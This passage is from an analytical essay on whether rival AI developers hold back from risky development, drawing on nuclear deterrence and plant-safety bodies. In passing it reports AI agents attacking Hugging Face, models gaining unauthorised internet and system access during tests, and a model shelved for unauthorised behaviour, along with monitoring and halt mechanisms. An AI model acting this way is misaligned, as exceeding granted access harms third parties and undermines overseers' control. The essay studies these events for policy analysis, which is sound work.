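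Some people think this analysis is too gloomy. In their view, if every decision-maker at a leading company believed that the next model would almost certainly kill everyone, including them, they would stop, whatever their rivals did.

Tan's formulas support this for extreme cases, even though D cancels. With a cost of 1 and a prize of 10, a developer that thinks its rival's system equally risky gives up once p is above 90 per cent, even if the rival will deploy anyway, because it is too unlikely to survive to collect the prize. The saviour premium also shrinks, since two systems that are both almost certain to kill everyone cannot differ much in safety. If the loss is nine times the prize, each developer's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rivals to do over a wide range of p, from 10 to 90 per cent.

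Most people do not want to die, so developers would probably stop if death were nearly certain, though there may be a few exceptions. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton asking whether it would be so bad if AI systems replaced humanity. It also quotes Musk saying that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Such remarks do not prove how anyone would act when making decisions for a company.

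That is little comfort, though, because the company leaders quoted above put the danger far below 90 per cent or give no figure. What matters is how they act at 10 or 20 per cent, and their companies are still building. *Making Sense of the Death Race* attributes this to habit and wishful thinking. Engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously in fifty years, and the bottom of Amodei's range is 10,000 times that. Anaesthetists once grew used to a death rate that later fell about a hundredfold, after they adopted simple monitoring standards. The book also suggests that some executives may not quite believe their own warnings. That may be true of some, but a developer could sincerely put the risk at 20 per cent and still carry on if it thought a rival's system would be riskier.

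### Could a warning shot bring estimates together?

A serious accident would give all developers some of the same evidence. How much they should change their estimates of catastrophe depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such an accident if catastrophe lies ahead divided by its probability if it does not. To update an estimate, we convert it to odds, multiply by this ratio, and convert the result back to a probability. The table shows the updated estimates for the five developers in the earlier example.

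| Estimate before the accident | After, if the ratio is 3 | After, if the ratio is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 11% |
| 6% | 16% | 28% |
| 12% | 29% | 45% |
| 20% | 43% | 60% |
| 35% | 62% | 76% |

An accident with a ratio of 3 leaves the most optimistic developer below 10 per cent, so that developer would still go ahead. An accident with a ratio of 6 moves all five above 10 per cent, although their estimates end up further apart in percentage points. Developers can therefore become willing to stop together without agreeing on an estimate. But someone who starts at 0.01 per cent, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, would need a ratio of more than 1,100 to reach 10 per cent, and it is hard to think of a survivable accident with a ratio that high.

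Real developers may not even agree on the ratio. One may see an accident as a warning of worse to come, while another sees it as proof that failures are survivable and that engineers can fix them. Nye describes the second reaction before 1914, when European governments grew complacent after crises in Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans passed without a general war.

They may also blame the developer instead of the technology. Tan predicts that a warning shot will speed up the race if developers think they are safer than their rivals, because a larger D increases the saviour premium. An accident at a rival's laboratory could increase that premium further. If the developer in the earlier example now put its rival's risk at 50 per cent and kept its own at 20, its threshold would fall from −11.25 to −36.25. The danger shown by the nuclear tests of the 1950s could less easily be blamed on one state,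 since the physics was the same for everyone.

The events of 2026 tested these ideas on a small scale. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon said the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of its work. According to TMTPost, he saw the attack as a warning that might help laboratories coordinate, but thought the race might still be hard to avoid. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Both already worked on AI safety. Gold and Shendruk published their objections within days, so the events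 of that summer had evidently not persuaded everyone.

Debate alone does not seem to resolve the disagreement either. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters argued for months, with rewards for persuading each other, but their estimates hardly converged.

Public statements can at least show developers that their rivals are worried too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says there is a real risk that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Other senior signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

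This kind of trust is harder to create between countries. When several heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown in September, China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The Qiushi essay appeared two months later, so a government can evidently take the danger seriously and still suspect that a rival who talks about it is trying to protect a lead.

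## What does holding back cost, and have AI developers done it?

A developer that takes the danger seriously still has to decide how much it will give up to avoid it. Nuclear leaders seldom gave up much by not attacking, because a state that doesn't launch its missiles still has them to deter its enemies. Restraint did sometimes mean accepting a worse outcome, as when the United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and a defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. But both times it kept its arsenal and the security that came with it.

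AI developers earn money by running their models, and each improvement is useful as soon as it works. According to AI Frontiers, even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon matters enormously in international politics, whereas the value of AI depends on how well it performs. Few customers, for example, would now pay much for the best AI model of 2023.

### The price of a pause

Parekh's late-November newsletter post *AI* (2026) compares the two leading companies. The second and last rows of the table follow from the other figures.

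| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue at the current rate | $81 billion | about $70 billion |
| Revenue per week | $1.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Value of the company | about $1.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Spending commitments for computing | $895 billion | $750 billion |
| Commitments as a multiple of annual revenue | 11 | 11 |

The commitments cover many years, and both companies expect to grow. But a company that has promised its suppliers eleven times its current annual revenue cannot go long without growing. Nuclear-armed states did not face this pressure, because taxpayers had already paid for the missiles in their silos.

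A company that pauses training can still sell its existing models, so it loses little revenue in the first few weeks. The greater loss is its lead over competitors. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones, so if a leading developer stopped improving its models and its followers kept up their pace, anyone could soon download a model as good as its best. A two-week pause uses 15 per cent of that lead. The developer therefore loses more the longer it pauses, whereas a nuclear state that had not used its weapons for thirty years was no weaker as a result.

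Short pauses are much easier to justify than long ones, as a rough calculation shows. If Anthropic earned nothing for two weeks, it would lose about $3 billion, or a quarter of 1 per cent of its value. Its owners would still gain if the pause lowered the chance of a disaster destroying the company by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A year without revenue would have to lower that chance by about 7 percentage points for them to gain, even if the company somehow kept its lead.

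### States, companies and executives

States expect to last, so a government that risks a catastrophe is risking a country that it and its successors will have to live in. Investors in a company can sell their shares quickly, and limited liability means they can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $1.2 trillion could gain $50 billion from a release that had a 1 per cent chance of doing $20 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $200 billion, four times the gain. But the owners can lose only the $1.2 trillion the company is worth, so their expected loss is $12 billion and the release looks profitable to them.

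Some companies have tried to weaken this incentive. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh a public purpose against profit. That permits restraint but does not require it, so much depends on the people in charge.

AI executives would share the physical danger of a global catastrophe. That danger should restrain an executive who thinks a fatal disaster is fairly likely and that waiting would make it less likely. A leader considering an attack on a well-armed nuclear state was in that position. The danger probably won't restrain an executive who expects only survivable accidents or who puts the risk of a fatal disaster at one in a thousand. It also gives an executive little reason to wait if a rival is about to build the same system with the same risk.

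Executives also stand to gain wealth, fame and in some cases a longer life. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he has survived an early cancer. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose faster progress would cut an executive's chance of dying of disease in the next decade from 8 to 5 per cent. A purely selfish executive should then hurry if doing so adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a fatal catastrophe, but wait if it adds 5. Hurrying would leave a healthy twenty-year-old worse off in both cases, because their chance of dying of disease in that time is well under 1 per cent.

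### What OpenAI gave up

Most of the direct evidence about restraint comes from OpenAI, because it had the most public accidents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. A day later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

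OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, lists the company's further measures. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided one by one which could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The most lasting burden may be the new monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

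Anthropic did not follow. A few days earlier, it had published a 186-page report and concluded from it that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after somebody mistakenly gave them internet access.

The slowdown kept OpenAI's new model from customers only briefly. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level on its scale of dangerous hacking ability. Within five weeks it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and the model was using so much computing power that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). At a staff meeting around the same time, Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated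 with rivals.

No coordinated pause followed, but OpenAI soon paused again alone, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

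During this second pause, the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, "AI #195", November 2026), so customers waited perhaps a month longer for an upgrade. This is still the most impressive of the company's decisions, because OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product over its own test results.

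### A Chinese developer's choice

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. But the model's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

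Still, Moonshot had no obvious commercial reason to make its model worse at anything. The decision is also evidence against the belief that Chinese developers will never hold back, which American companies often cite as a reason not to slow down.

| Act of restraint | What the developer gave up | For how long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Anthropic said it did not need to pause |
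| OpenAI's autumn pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic had called for slower progress, but not for a halt |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned October release | Until GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Moonshot released a new model in October and Anthropic in November |
| Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material | About a sixth of the gain on a hacking test | Until someone retrains the model | Zhipu had already released an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities |

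### Promises to pause

A developer can also commit itself in advance, before it knows what it would lose by pausing. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to put safeguards in place at once if a model reached a Critical level during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. That promise seems to have had some effect, since the August measures were partly a response to Astra's possible Critical rating. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the standard, and its leaders can reject its safety group's advice. The policy also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards.

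OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the policy, and its first suggestions were stricter. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, as a goal.

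Anthropic's promises have become less binding. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that no longer required it to stop while its rivals continued. In June it called for a way to coordinate a pause globally, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. That leaves the decision to the company at the moment when it would have the most to lose by stopping.

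### The proposal for agreed limits

Both companies now say that developers have to share any serious restraint. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did say that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that without common rules, cautious developers would fall behind.

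They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure on 22 November and published OpenAI's figures. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought common safety measures were too urgent to wait (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

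Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected to basing a limit on loss. He argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because loss measures a model before reinforcement learning begins, so a developer could stop at the permitted loss and then make the model far more capable without breaking the rule.

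Limiting the computing power used in training might work even less well, because efficient methods let a developer make great progress under such a limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in a training run, and that many used far fewer.

The exchange was at least reciprocal. OpenAI gave away a commercial secret, and Anthropic, its closest rival, did the same 12 days later. But a company gives up much less by publishing a chart than by stopping a training run, and the charts show that neither company has stopped training. As 机器之心 reports, Anthropic's chart includes unreleased models from August, September and November, the last of them well ahead of anything it sells. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model from November.

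Whether a limit would hold depends on whether the developers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. Both games fit the situation Axios describes, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but whoever slows down alone risks defeat, though Axios calls it a classic Prisoner's Dilemma. If the companies mean what they say and would stop if the others did, they are in a Stag Hunt, and a limit that outsiders could check might be enough. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, they would sign the agreement and look for ways around it.

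In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) observes that when Amodei called for slower progress in September, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason for suspicion, since a common limit can benefit the leader by helping to keep the others behind. But Altman, whose company Karpf thought was losing, also responded favourably. By late November the two companies' best models had the same score in Parekh's comparison, so neither had an obvious lead over the other to protect, though both were ahead of everyone else.

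Governments have not yet forced AI developers to slow down. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By Axios' count, roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on hopes for AI, so a government that ordered a slowdown would also risk a crash.

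### Should worried staff leave?

A developer that stops may lose researchers who want to work on the best models, but it may also keep safety-minded researchers who would leave a careless company. By August 2026, several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

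Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urges more safety-minded employees to leave in "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (October 2026). Departures put pressure on companies that compete for a small number of experts, but they also remove the people most likely to notice that a model is misbehaving and to argue for holding it back. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market because its own researchers raised concerns about it. Threatening to leave may therefore do more good than leaving, although the threat will soon stop working if nobody ever carries it out.

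The companies reply that careful people should build AI. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that visible caution attracts staff and that rivals then copy it to compete for them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. But he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He wants legislation instead, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human control.

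### Is it the danger or the price?

The events of 2026 support two readings. The hopeful reading is that developers hold back once they can see a danger. OpenAI acted soon after each serious incident, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before the model had harmed any customer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future.

On the other reading, developers hold back only briefly and when they lose little by it. OpenAI's two full pauses lasted 25 days in total. It kept selling its existing models during both and launched a potentially Critical model soon after the first. Axios wrote in August that both leading companies were taking precautions but "neither is stopping". OpenAI also had other reasons to look careful, since it was preparing to sell shares and had just attacked another company by accident.

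A visible danger that takes a large sacrifice to avoid would test which reading is better, and developers may already face one. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors, and that this could exceed people's ability to control it. The direct response would be for a developer to stop using its best models for that work. That would be a far greater sacrifice than a two-week pause, and no leading developer has announced that it will do so alone. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic committed at once to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but would limit the pace of progress only by agreement with others.

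The second reading therefore explains more. Visible danger does prompt restraint, but how long the restraint lasts seems to depend on the losses it brings. Nuclear leaders who refrained from attacking never faced losses that grew every week, so their example is weak evidence that AI developers would keep holding back under those conditions. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger, and OpenAI's 25 days are about 7 per cent of one year.

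## Do rival operators of dangerous plants make a better comparison?

The dangers people fear from advanced AI are more like those of a nuclear power station than those of a nuclear missile. A power station's owner runs it every day to make money and does not mean it to hurt anyone. If it fails badly, the harm reaches people who had no say in running it, and other operators suffer too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares AI development with several dangerous industries and finds nuclear energy the most direct parallel. It argues that comparing AI with civil reactors avoids the main objections to comparing it with nuclear weapons.

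American plant operators set up a body to police each other because an accident at one plant would hurt all of them. Optimists hope AI developers will do the same, but the operators acted only after an accident had happened.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. It shut down automatically and a valve opened to relieve the pressure, as designed. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel made the valve appear closed. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

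Staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same fault 18 months earlier. They too had cut back the water, but their reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The accident hurt the whole industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, stopped licensing new reactors for about a year and demanded expensive changes to existing ones. Utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors over the next few years, though rising costs and weak demand for electricity were already reasons to do so. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, writes that the owners quickly realised they were "hostages of each other". They all depended on public trust in nuclear power, which any one of them could destroy.

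In 1975 Congress made every reactor owner liable for part of the cost of a serious accident at any other owner's plant, with payment due only after the accident. This shared liability changed very little. As Trout points out, the operators did not create an effective body to police themselves until after an actual accident.

Suppose there are 27 operators, and each can spend 5 on a precaution that lowers every operator's expected loss by 1. An operator that acts alone spends 5 to save itself 1, so it does better not to act. If all 27 act, each spends 5 and saves 27. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and making everyone more aware of the danger does not solve it. The risk of losing its own plant gives each operator a further reason to take care, but not enough reason to protect all the others.

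### How the institute works

The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident. A *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, from the planning stage, lists INPO's main tasks as setting benchmarks for the whole industry, evaluating plants independently and helping operators learn from each other's experience. Davis-Besse had shown that operators needed to share their experience.

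INPO's main tool is the inspection, which works roughly as follows.

1. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends two weeks at a site, watching how it runs and reviewing its data.
2. The team reports on strengths and on areas for improvement, and the plant's leaders reply in writing with what they will do.
3. INPO gives the plant a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5.
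4. The chief executives of all the operators meet to discuss the results.
5. The industry's own insurer uses the inspections when it sets premiums.

The details of the visits come from Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment and incidents, and operators can compare their plants with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

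Most of the pressure comes from other executives. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives must attend the meeting on plant evaluations. One of them, Michael Morris of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units but was less clear about two of its coal-fired ones. A bad rating given in front of everyone else who runs a nuclear company is harder for an executive to ignore than a consultant's report.

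The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), belongs to the operators it covers and sells policies only to members of INPO. In the arithmetic above, the precaution would be worth buying if an insurer charged an operator without it more than 4 extra. According to Trout, INPO still relies mostly on peer pressure.

When peer pressure failed, INPO turned to the government. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the operator ignored INPO's criticism for years, and in 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. Trout reports that INPO got a plant owner's two top executives removed by sharing damaging information with the regulator.

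People speak more freely to inspectors who will not publish what they hear, but confidentiality also keeps people living near a plant from seeing its rating. Fear for a shared reputation can lead companies to hide a danger as well as to fix it. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, Trout writes, and they did.

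### Did the plants become safer?

In 1980 the average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times because something had gone outside its safe limits. By 2000 the average was below one a year. Over the same period, the reactors went from producing 56 per cent of their possible output to producing 88 per cent.

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. Dividing three by that number, as with the years since Hiroshima, gives a highest plausible risk of about 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year. At that rate, a hundred reactors would still have a meltdown about every 15 years, so the fall in automatic shutdowns is better evidence of improvement than the absence of disasters.

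INPO's share of the credit is harder to establish, because all the operators joined and left no American plants outside the system for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to protest movements and tougher enforcement. INPO and the NRC also both missed the damage at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

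Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives INPO much of the credit, drawing on more than a hundred interviews. He describes appalling safety practices before 1979 and argues that INPO changed what people in the industry expected of each other. Operators had treated a reactor much like any other boiler. INPO, whose staff included many former nuclear navy officers, taught them to see a badly run plant as a professional disgrace. In Rees's account, the common danger gave operators a motive, but INPO had to turn it into standards that somebody checked. Trout also calls the system an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though he has an interest in the subject because he works for a company that insures AI.

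### Conditions that helped

The industry survived the accident that led it to found the institute. The accident ruined a reactor and frightened operators but killed no one at the site, and it gave them evidence that they could not dismiss as theory. An industry that did not survive its first serious accident would have no chance to respond in this way.

INPO has had a regulator behind it from the beginning. The NRC can revoke a plant's licence, and Trout cites research suggesting that the system stays effective only because operators expect more regulation if it fails. This makes the plant operators' shared downside rather different from a global AI catastrophe. Most of the harm to other operators after Three Mile Island came from the response of regulators, investors and the public, so it resembled retaliation, except that the punishment also fell on companies that had done nothing wrong.

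Every plant operator belonged to INPO, and its inspectors visited the worst plants as well as the best. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO had 27 members, and they gave it ample authority to press any one of them for change. Leaving was expensive because of NEIL's rule.

The utilities were also mostly regional monopolies in 1979. A company in Michigan could not win customers in Pennsylvania by skipping maintenance, and state regulators usually let it pass reasonable safety costs on to its customers. The prize for getting ahead, written as V in the notation for races between AI developers, was close to zero, so operators could lend each other inspectors without helping a rival.

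Competition did come later, when some states opened their electricity markets in the 1990s. The economist Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse at the plants whose owners then had to compete. That is encouraging, but those companies were running existing reactors under a safety system nearly twenty years old, and they were competing to sell the same electricity rather than to be first with a more powerful reactor.

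INPO also asked its members only to run existing plants carefully, which was profitable because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. A safer AI agent may likewise be easier to sell. But the restraint that matters most in AI is leaving the best model unused, or not using it to design the next one, and a developer that does either gives up something valuable. INPO's history is therefore good evidence that rivals can learn to take precautions together, but weak evidence that they will agree to that kind of restraint.

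### Chernobyl and the world's operators

Chernobyl showed how much harder this is across borders. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test and burned for about ten days. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation.

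Secrecy had also helped cause the accident. Three years earlier, engineers starting up a similar reactor in Lithuania had found that lowering its control rods, which should reduce the power, could briefly increase it. Nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl, who lowered the rods just before the explosion. The operators at Three Mile Island had not been properly warned about the earlier incident at Davis-Besse either, but a state monopoly ran the Soviet plants, so commercial rivalry could not explain the failure there.

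In May 1989 operators from around the world met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear power station belongs to it. Engineers from other companies, often foreign ones, review each plant. American and Soviet staff were visiting each other's stations before the Soviet Union collapsed. Their governments still had thousands of warheads aimed at each other, but they could allow the visits because running reactors safely gave neither side a military advantage.

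WANO is weaker than INPO. It has no worldwide regulator to turn to when an operator ignores it, national regulators vary greatly in strength, and no single insurer covers all its members. The Tokyo Electric Power Company belonged to WANO when a tsunami struck its Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. WANO's reviewers had concentrated on how people ran a plant, and had looked much less at whether its design could withstand such a wave. Afterwards WANO extended the reviews to design and emergency planning, and aimed to visit each plant every four years instead of every six.

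The damage to the industry crossed borders too. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after Fukushima, and Trout notes that foreign accidents strengthened successful campaigns against nuclear power in Germany and Switzerland. Operators had a common interest after Chernobyl, but WANO still lacked the powers INPO had. The useful precedent for AI is narrow. American and Chinese developers could exchange lessons from accidents without first settling their rivalry, provided the lessons did not also help them build stronger models.

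### What AI developers have set up

AI's closest counterpart to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May, also lists Amazon and Meta as members. The list does not include any Chinese developer or xAI, the American developer that Elon Musk founded.

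Members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get past their safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models
- dangerous abilities, including skill at cyberattacks and acting without human direction

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum reports that this has already led to concrete improvements at member companies. Outsiders have little evidence for judging that claim, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement worked in detail.

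The Forum has good reasons for keeping the exchange confidential and narrow. Companies will share less if they expect it to lead to fines, lawsuits or lost business, and competition law limits what rivals may arrange with each other. The Forum also argues that near misses should usually be reported voluntarily, because a duty to report everything would make the important cases harder to find. INPO keeps near misses confidential too, but its inspectors can find problems that a plant has not reported, while the Forum has announced no inspections, ratings or penalties.

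The two bodies also admit members differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a track record of safety among the conditions for joining. This condition protects the Forum's reputation but excludes the developers that most need pressure from their peers. Trout thinks the Forum could grow into something like INPO but has a very long way to go.

A stronger body may be coming. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*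 (2026). If they do, they will have moved about as fast after the July attack on Hugging Face as the nuclear operators did in 1979.

The provisionally named Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that its planners had not decided who could join or whether the authority should test models itself. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the leading companies would use the standards to keep smaller competitors out.

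FINRA's authority comes from the government. The law requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The three AI companies first wanted federal oversight as well, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. 李 reports that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had opposed it publicly. Without government backing, a company that dislikes an audit can leave.

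| | INPO | WANO | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every American operator | Every commercial operator in the world | Six American companies in May 2026 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, others undecided |
| Inspections | About every two years | About every four years | None announced | Outside tests, with details undecided |
| Pressure on members | Ratings, meetings of chief executives, insurance | Reviews by other operators | None announced | Not settled |
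| Government behind it | A regulator that can revoke licences | National regulators of uneven strength | None | None in the September plan |

The wider pledges of 2026 do not fill the gaps. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six AI companies and Trump reached an accord in September, but nobody announced a way to enforce it, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

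Trout would use insurance to supply the missing pressure. A law could require leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one insurer they owned jointly, as nuclear operators own NEIL. The insurer would inspect its members and charge careless ones more. This could work for an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. But Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, and insurance cannot compensate anyone for a catastrophe that kills the insurer's customers too.

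It is also uncertain whether AI companies are hostages of each other in the way that nuclear operators were. If the public and the government would punish the whole industry for one company's accident, each company has a reason to watch the others. But Trout notes that a government may instead rescue an industry it considers vital to the economy or national security, and that companies have less reason to fear a backlash when a rescue is more likely. After Three Mile Island, the NRC kept the undamaged reactor next to the melted one shut for six years, whereas OpenAI launched a more capable model within two months of the attack on Hugging Face.

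### Climate change and Asilomar

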